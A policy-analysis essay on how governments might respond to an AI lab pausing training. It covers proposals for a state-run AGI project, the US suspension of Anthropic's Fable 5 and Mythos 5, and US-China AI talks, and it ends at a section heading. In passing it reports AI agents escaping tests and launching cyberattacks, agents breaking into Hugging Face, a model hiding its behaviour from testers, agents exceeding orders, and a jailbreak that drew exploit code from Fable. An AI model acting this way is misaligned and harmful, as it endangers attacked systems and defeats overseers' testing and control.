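Amodei, in his proposal for pacing, accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with a slowdown. None had a clear answer, and their policies implied that larger was always better. Qian argues that fear of losing to China influences them more than benchmark results do.

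David Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Yet 80,000 Hours notes that, as Trump's AI adviser, he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. He may have thought that foreign dependence on American chips was worth more than the months lost, but he was willing to give up some of the lead for other goals.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November probably reduced the American lead over China by too little for Epoch's index to detect. Anthropic alone put off one stage of training, and another American lab was close behind it. Even if every American lab had stopped all progress for those six weeks, a seven-month lead would have shrunk by at most a month and a half.

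## Whether a private pause would bring on a government-run AGI project

If officials thought a pause was shrinking the country's lead over China too much, the government could go beyond helping the paused lab's rivals and build the technology itself. In a government-run project, the state would own or direct the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work. The argument that a pause would bring on such a project assumes that the labs say the technology is too dangerous for them to continue, while officials think it is too important to stop. Officials might then conclude that private companies should not get to decide whether development stops.

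For a pause to lead to a government-run project, officials would have to accept that the next models will be powerful enough to justify an enormous public programme. They would also have to reject the labs' warning that building them is too dangerous, or think that the state could do it more safely. An official who agrees with Trump that the labs' concerns are a hoax would expect the labs to resume work on their own.

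Whether a pause leads to a state project also depends on how many labs stop. If only one does, the government can buy the next model from a competitor, which costs much less than building one. A state project would be needed only if all the leading labs stopped, or if the one that stopped was so far ahead that no other lab could replace it.

### Who has called for a takeover, and why

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, before any of the pauses and two months after OpenAI fired him as a researcher. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the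 companies might keep their owners and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

Aschenbrenner called this a prediction, though he also argued that a state project was the least bad option. He had money at stake, since he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up. The political ones were not, although the deadline has not passed yet. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and no president had used the Defense Production Act for such a project.

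In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first among its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of almost all others. The commission planned to work with private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so its proposal would help them race to AGI rather than replace them.

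The proposal was poorly supported. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* points out that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report, and suggests that someone inserted the passage. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the proposal threadbare.

By 2026 the subject had moved from forecasts to party politics. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'* quotes David Sacks's reply that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government and could produce a "CCP-style social credit system". But Sacks said he understood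 the plan's appeal, because the labs' own chief executives kept telling people that AI would destroy their jobs. His remark suggests that a lab could increase support for nationalisation by frightening the public, which announcing a safety pause might well do.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has given different reasons why AI labs might be nationalised. In March he said that labs that threatened white-collar jobs while snubbing the military were inviting nationalisation (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). In June he predicted that full nationalisation would be the left's mainstream position within two years (Constantin, 2026). By September he was saying that the labs "have to be nationalized" because his clients would otherwise sue them for taking business data and ideas (Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability*).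 Karp's book argues for a partnership between the state and software companies (Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare*, 2026), so his predictions may be closer to threats than to policy proposals.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls on the American left to use the Defense Production Act to seize the labs and pay their owners nothing.

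None of these people gives a safety pause as the reason for state control. Ackerman is appalled by nearly the opposite, that researchers keep building something they believe might kill everyone. A pause would partly address his complaint, but he would still object to the lab's owners having the power to start again.

### What the law allows

State control comes in degrees. Officials can already use some of the powers below, while others would need a new law.

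| Form of control | Legal basis | Main limit | Could it restart halted training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Ordinary purchasing law | The lab can turn down the contract | Only if the lab agrees |
| Security rules | Export-control law, clearances for secret work | They restrict access to models | No |
| Blocking or shutting down models | Proposed bills | Congress has not passed them | No |
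| Compelled orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | Firms can refuse orders for things they do not supply | Doubtful |
| A joint project | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Firms must volunteer | Yes, if the firms want to |
| A government stake | Agreement with the company, or a new law | A small stake gives little control | Perhaps, through the board |
| Seizure | A new law | The government must pay compensation | Yes, if enough staff stay |

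Security rules can take effect very quickly, but an order like the Commerce Department's in June 2026 can only stop people from using a model. That order cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

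Most of the powers that Congress is considering would also be more useful for enforcing a lab's pause than for ending it. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and a House bill would let the Homeland Security secretary throttle or shut down AI products. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, wants an agency that could order a pause.

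The Defense Production Act comes closer to letting officials order the work done. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government might use this power to compel labs to take contracts for a central project, then claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody could train a frontier model outside it. The companies would keep their owners, but the result could resemble nationalisation.

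According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A president could plausibly say this about advanced chips, but it would be harder to say about research that a lab has stopped doing. The Defense Production Act also does not stop the lab's scientists from resigning. Hegseth's threat to use the act on Anthropic concerned only a model that already existed.

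In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president can declare a national emergency himself, so this might not restrain him much. The act also needs regular renewal. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). Most of the act's powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but the administration was still announcing new uses in October (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

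Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay for new production, but not on the scale of the AI industry's spending. Congress normally has to pass a law to authorise a purchase or subsidy programme of more than $50 million. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the act for 2027, more than half of it for chemicals, minerals, munitions and missiles. The full request is about 4 per cent of what four technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

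Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows competitors to make joint plans for national defence, which is the closest legal route to Aschenbrenner's voluntary merger. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to increase munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Pentagon official in charge said he had been working on the agreement since around September. That is about nine months for a willing industry with an urgent shortage, and labs that have just stopped work out of fear would probably need longer.

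The U.S. government can take a stake in a company most simply when the company agrees, as Intel did in 2025. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government also obtained a "golden share" that gave it unusual power over U.S. Steel's operations.

The leading case on government seizure of companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered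 letting presidents seize plants during strikes and decided against it.

A president who seized a lab by decree today would be in a similar position to Truman, but would lack a legal option that Truman had. In 1952 the Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property. Truman did not use that power, and Congress let it expire in 1953.

Congress could pass a new law, as it did in 1946 when it gave the government ownership of the material for atomic bombs and nearly all the plants that made it. But the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, so Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would probably fail in court. The outcome for Sanders's plan is less certain, because judges would have to decide whether making a company hand over half its stock was a tax or a taking of property.

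### How much compute a project could gather

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how large a national project could be. They assumed that the government would combine the private sector's chips and spend about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. Apollo's share, 0.8 per cent, would be about $244 billion a year.

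They estimated the compute in two ways. Three years of spending at the Apollo program's rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A projection of Nvidia's sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip when the boom began), enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known in July 2025 and two years ahead of the existing trend.

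The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government gave the project priority. That seems optimistic, because the Portsmouth campus needs a similar amount of power and may not be finished until 2032.

Private spending has also made part of the estimate out of date. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to make capital investments in 2026 worth roughly three times the Apollo figure, although some of that money pays for other things. A national project would therefore matter more for pooling chips than for adding money.

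Berg and Ho estimated that merging existing computing power would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. On the Institute for Progress's scale, that is a gain of six and a half to seven and a half months. Of the responses to a pause discussed so far, only a merger of the labs could easily pass the two-month threshold in the San Francisco lab's case.

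The real gain would be smaller, at least at first. The chips are spread across many sites, and some differ in design. Many are used to answer customers' requests, so the government would have to shut down popular services to use them all for training. A paused lab's training chips would be the easiest to take, because nobody outside the lab would notice their absence. Berg and Ho also warn that very large training runs need months of smaller experiments first, and that a war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for a project, could cut off the chip supply.

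### What would set it off

The pauses of 2026 provide limited evidence. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks called the fear of AI "a panic". In their statements about the pauses, Trump, Sacks, Kratsios and Clayton did not propose that the government take over the labs' work. They may have discussed it in private, but Sacks had spent June arguing against nationalisation.

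Senior officials reportedly held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in them or part of their profits. The pauses cannot have caused those talks, because Adam Thierer cited the reports in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an article the free-market R Street Institute published on 8 June, more than a month before OpenAI's first halt.

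Thierer also provides the best evidence that restraint can encourage calls for state control. He writes that talk of nationalisation revived after Anthropic said in the spring that Mythos was too powerful to release to the public straight away. Anthropic was withholding a release rather than halting training, and people may have been reacting to what the model could do. But a lab could hardly explain a pause without describing the abilities that worry it, so a pause might prompt a similar reaction.

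Aschenbrenner did not list a pause among his triggers for a government project. He expected alarming demonstrations, such as a model that helped a novice make a biological weapon or hacked critical systems by itself, and the discovery that Chinese spies had got into the labs. A mild version of the hacking scenario happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington responded by increasing its oversight of the labs, but it did not take ownership of them. A state project would probably require a much more harmful incident, and even then officials might prefer to shut the dangerous models down.

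A clear Chinese lead is more likely to trigger a government-run project. It could alarm officials who already see AI as a race, even if they don't trust the labs' warnings. The closest precedent is Truman's decision to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet atomic test, although he already had a government laboratory to give the order to. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close much of the gap in July 2026, the US government tightened chip controls that November and left development to the companies.

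If every American lab stopped for a year, China could overtake the United States, and that could lead the government to start its own AGI project even if officials had ignored the halt itself. Anthropic's six-week delay could not have that effect.

The government could not organise a project in time to replace three months of lost training. Albert Einstein signed his letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, and the full-scale American effort began more than two years later, in December 1941. Aschenbrenner notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi had just $6,000 for his research during the first part of that period.

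### One project or several labs

Some people would welcome a state project for safety reasons. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better for the government to build AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a state project on security grounds, claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, someone less careful could steal a cautious American lab's model and finish developing it. The study concedes that a secure national project would be hard to set up.

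A single project could also pause more effectively than a single company. If it contained all the leading labs, no domestic rival could overtake it, and a three-month pause would delay the frontier by three months, rather than two as in the San Francisco lab's case. Aschenbrenner gives this as a reason for the state to take charge, since competing firms might each be afraid to give up any of the country's lead for safety.

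Officials might not use that freedom. Aschenbrenner imagines the project's leaders considering a three-month delay because of ambiguous safety tests, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. Officials who had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to carry on. Researchers who wanted to stop could advise them, as Oppenheimer's committee advised Truman, but could no longer halt the work themselves.

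State control would not remove the danger of leaving decisions that could harm millions to one person. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks the nuclear comparison is useful here because unelected AI executives make such decisions. But an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and some members of Congress have tried to change that. Moving control to the government would still improve accountability, because a president answers to voters and can face impeachment. Gibbons favours oversight and rules that apply to every company.

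Thierer objects that officials would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support, and would no longer learn from competition which ones work. He counts minority stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation and opposes them too, preferring broad taxes and general regulations. His argument is strongest for ordinary products and weaker for a dangerous training run, where competition may reward the company that takes the fewest precautions.

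A different objection is that governments do not usually need to own the technologies their armies depend on. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the examples of electricity, steel and computing, which the state mostly buys from private suppliers. This fits what the Pentagon did in 2026, when it replaced Claude by signing contracts with other companies. The objection would be weaker if all the suppliers had paused.

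The strongest warning against a crash project is about how China would react. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive advantage. The rival might steal the research, sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

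Private data centres are as easy to find as government ones, so state ownership would not create this risk. But Beijing would learn more about American intentions from a government takeover than from another corporate data centre, especially if the takeover came just after US labs had called the work too dangerous to continue.

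## Security reasons for a government to welcome a pause

Even officials who care only about national security and want the United States to stay ahead of China could have good reasons to welcome a lab's pause. A powerful model can harm the country that builds it, and an adversary can obtain it. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models because it feared they would end up with an adversary.

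### Attacks, theft and unreliable weapons

If an American lab loses control of a model that can break into computer networks, the first victims are likely to be American. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model that escaped in July carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. The model escaped during a test, so a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the attacks. An official who protects banks or power stations has reason to want such a lab to stop until it can contain its agents.

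The cyber skills that make AI models useful to attackers also help defenders find flaws first. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), losing Anthropic's models in June stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. A pause in training avoids most of that harm because existing models stay in use.

The most valuable thing a spy could take from a lab is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Combined with the model's architecture, they make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A thief would therefore get the model itself, rather than the imitation that Chinese labs get by distilling an American model. The thief could also run it without many of the lab's safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block dangerous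 requests.

Time spent protecting the weights could therefore preserve more of the lead than it uses up. Suppose every American lab stopped for three months to improve its security, China kept its present pace, and a theft would wipe out the whole seven-month lead. The halt would certainly shorten the lead by three months. Counting only the lead, it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a theft by more than 43 percentage points (three divided by seven), which is a lot to expect from three months' work. For a six-week halt, the threshold would be about 21 points.

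The security argument for a pause is weaker if only one lab stops, because spies who could not break into that lab could try a competitor whose model was two months behind. A lab can also improve its security while it trains. Stopping helps mainly if the same engineers have to do both jobs, or if the next model would be too tempting a target to build before the defences are ready.

Military commanders also worry that an agent might exceed its instructions and attack a network without being told to, starting or widening a conflict. A lab that pauses training when it sees such behaviour could keep the Pentagon from building its plans around an unreliable model. But the Pentagon could also protect itself by refusing to use the model while the lab kept training to fix the problem.

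### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

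In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. He also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

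Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Reuters saw the letter, and iTnews published Reuters' account in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic disputed the evidence from the first day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It argued that if the government treated every lab the same way, recalling models on those grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

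Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, Amazon's report showed a gap in Fable's safeguards without showing that Fable gave attackers anything new.

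Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

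Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did agree, it is hard to see why Fable had to come off the market for everyone.

Some observers suspected that hostility to Anthropic played a part in the order, since the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk only months before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that speculation and said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. A week after the order, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* mentioned another possible cause, a report that Anthropic had given more partners access to its restricted models without the government's permission.

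The administration also restrained OpenAI that month. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, it asked the company to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released the model first to a small group of vetted partners. This suggests that officials were not worried only about Anthropic's models. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own, so hostility toward Anthropic may still have affected how officials acted.

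### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said the letters don't necessarily go through the multi-department review that licence applications get, and that this one did not.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it.

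The law firm considers the second finding plausible on its facts, given the models' reported abilities in cyberattacks. But the regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. Lawyers at Mayer Brown found no precedent for an order that broad.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic's users only sent the model requests over the internet and got answers back, without ever receiving the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

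Commerce could reply that foreign labs can distil a model through ordinary access to it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this argument would probably fail. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce to ask whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires for new controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

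The weak legal footing matters for the prediction that Washington would back a paused lab's rivals, because it suggests that officials who see an urgent threat may act first and find legal authority afterwards. Here they did so to hold back a leading American model, while their stated policy favored speed.

### How it ended, and whether rivals gained

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, including American companies and agencies that operate or defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

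Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for government testing.

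Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, then began drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Under their proposal, the rating depends on how much new ability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they might have settled whether Amazon's finding justified a recall without shutting the model off first.

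The Chinese company Zhipu gained the clearest publicity. It released GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic disabled Fable 5, and its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed out that his model was open. In *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, Shen (2026) reports that the shutdown led businesses around the world to reconsider their dependence on American AI. An analyst took Zhipu's rally as a sign that investors saw an opening. The company must have prepared the launch before the American order, so the order helped its marketing more than its research.

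It is less clear that American rivals gained. After its return, Fable 5 sold more slowly than Anthropic's earlier flagships, and OpenAI's revenue rose. 24 Kanal's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* reports this from an analysis of spending by 70,000 American companies. But price seems to be the main cause in that analysis, because customers moved routine work to cheaper models and GPT-5.6 cost much less to use.

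None of these accounts describes officials giving contracts or compute to a rival because of the suspension. OpenAI could not take full advantage of Anthropic's absence, since the government had asked it to limit its own new model. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### Trump on controls and China

On 29 July, a month after the suspension ended and with the OpenAI break-in in the news, a reporter asked Trump about AI controls. "We're looking at controls," he replied, describing the technology as "freewheeling a little bit". He also said that China had virtually no controls and that he did not want restrictions to leave the United States in second place.

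By September Trump was arguing that he already had enough power. *Доналд Тръмп смята опасенията за ИИ за част от „болна конспирация“* (2026), a Bulgarian article on Vesti.bg based on Reuters, reports that he claimed large criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies. He said his administration had stopped people like Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things and would continue to do so. He was probably referring to the June suspension, although he may also have meant the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

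So although Trump objected to a general slowdown, he did not object to stopping a particular company when his own officials saw a threat. That is some reason to expect him to tolerate a halt that he thinks protects the country, but a weaker reason to expect him to welcome one that a lab chose for itself, especially if the lab also asked for new laws.

### Pauses and talks with China

If the United States visibly raced to develop AI, Beijing could speed up its own programme or, in the extreme case that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, sabotage the American one. A public halt might ease Chinese officials' fears if they believed it. But they might suspect that the work was continuing in secret, or see a chance to catch up.

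A pause could also help diplomats. If Washington wants Beijing to accept limits on AI, slower American development is one of the most valuable things it can offer in return. But a lab that pauses unconditionally gives this away before negotiations begin. Diplomats would prefer American labs that were ready to pause if Chinese labs did too, and that could prove they had paused.

The two governments discussed AI risks in 2026 but did not come close to such a bargain. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By July, officials were planning separate AI talks for September, according to *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

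At the September summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel does not oblige either side to stop the training that produced the agent.

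US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider dialogue with China in a speech on 10 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) says he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

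Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

The American account is narrower and more definite than the Chinese report, which says Xi urged further work on AI in general. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, The Straits Times reports.

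Neither account mentions limits on training or a way to check what the other side is building. The agreement Bessent described would also be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a model made a military decision. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the race for AI supremacy, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

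On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A pause by American labs might give Trump a concession to offer there, but he has shown little interest in making such a deal.

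### Why officials might still want training to continue

Most of these security fears give officials a reason to restrict a model's use or protect it better, but fewer require a lab to stop training.

| Fear | What would address it | Does training have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attackers use the model | Restricting access | No |
| Spies steal the weights | Better protection | Only if the lab cannot do both at once |
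| Agents escape during training or tests | Stronger containment | Yes, until the lab can contain them |
| Soldiers rely on a model that exceeds its orders | Longer testing before use | No |
| Beijing fears an American sprint | A halt that Beijing can verify | Yes |

The June suspension fits the first row. Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models but did not tell Anthropic to stop building the next one. The order probably disrupted research by shutting out foreign employees, but he exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later. The case is therefore good evidence that a government that favours speed will block a release, but much weaker evidence that it would welcome a halt in training.

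Officials may also want a dangerous model for themselves. The first users to get Mythos 5 back were organisations that defend critical infrastructure, and the NSA had been using an earlier version for its own work. An intelligence agency would want to keep a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks away from foreigners, but it would also want the model finished. If a lab stopped training because its next model was too good at hacking, that agency might be the first part of the government to object.

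Kessler warned at the hearing that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer bypassed the voluntary review that Trump set up in June. Officials with that power can let a lab finish a model and then decide who may have it, so a pause looks less necessary to anyone who fears foreign users more than the model itself.

Officials may also trust their own findings of danger more than a company's. In June they acted on a risk that Anthropic said was minor, whereas in a safety pause the lab would be warning of a danger that the government had not found. Kessler said the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". If the San Francisco lab reported that its model hid its behaviour from testers, and CAISI's own tests then found nothing unusual, an official could dismiss the warning on those grounds, even though the model might have hidden its behaviour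 from CAISI too.

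## How Britain and the European Union might respond

Neither Britain nor the European Union has an independent company at the frontier of AI, so neither could replace a halted American lab with one of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the best-known European developer, but it has never led Epoch's index. In early 2025 Britain and the EU shifted their focus from regulating AI to growing their own AI industries. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, both wanted more control over AI, but only the EU already had a law it could use.

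### Britain's plan for growth

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, was published on 13 January 2025. Clifford wanted Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI" and to have national champions at the frontier by the end of the decade. He didn't expect private investors alone to fund a new challenger to the leading firms, so he recommended that the state take an activist role, more like that of Japan's trade ministry in the 1960s. A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer companies investment, data-centre sites, public data and help moving staff to Britain. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their models.

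The offer was open to existing frontier companies as well as new ones, so a halted American lab could qualify as easily as its rivals. The UK government accepted the idea of the unit the same day, but did not include direct investment in its own list of tools. It also chose Culham, in Oxfordshire, for a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. OpenAI's campus at Portsmouth is due to have 16 times that capacity.

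Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote in a foreword that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast". He was talking more about jobs, investment and exports than about defeating China. The same document promised to consult on a law covering critical risks from the next generation of the most powerful models, and to give the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, its own legal footing.

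In February, Britain refused to sign the final statement of the Paris summit at which Vance spoke, saying it lacked "practical clarity". *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in Computing, interpreted the refusal as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would rely on innovation without regulation. The statement was not binding, so refusing to sign it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

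### From safety to security

Three days after the summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would work more closely with defence scientists. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement unless he meant its testing of dangerous capabilities.

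Ten days after Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, presented the renaming as a retreat, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's later work supports him. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, covered early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, which had appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A lab that halted because its model hid its behaviour from testers would therefore find people at AISI who already studied the problem, whereas at CAISI it might first have to show that the risk was demonstrable.

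On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, negotiated by the Sovereign AI unit, on using AI in public services and science. Agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed later in 2025. All three companies were then partners in Britain's growth plans, and AISI also tested their models. Ministers therefore have reason to stay on good terms with both a lab that pauses and its rivals.

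### The law that Labour promised

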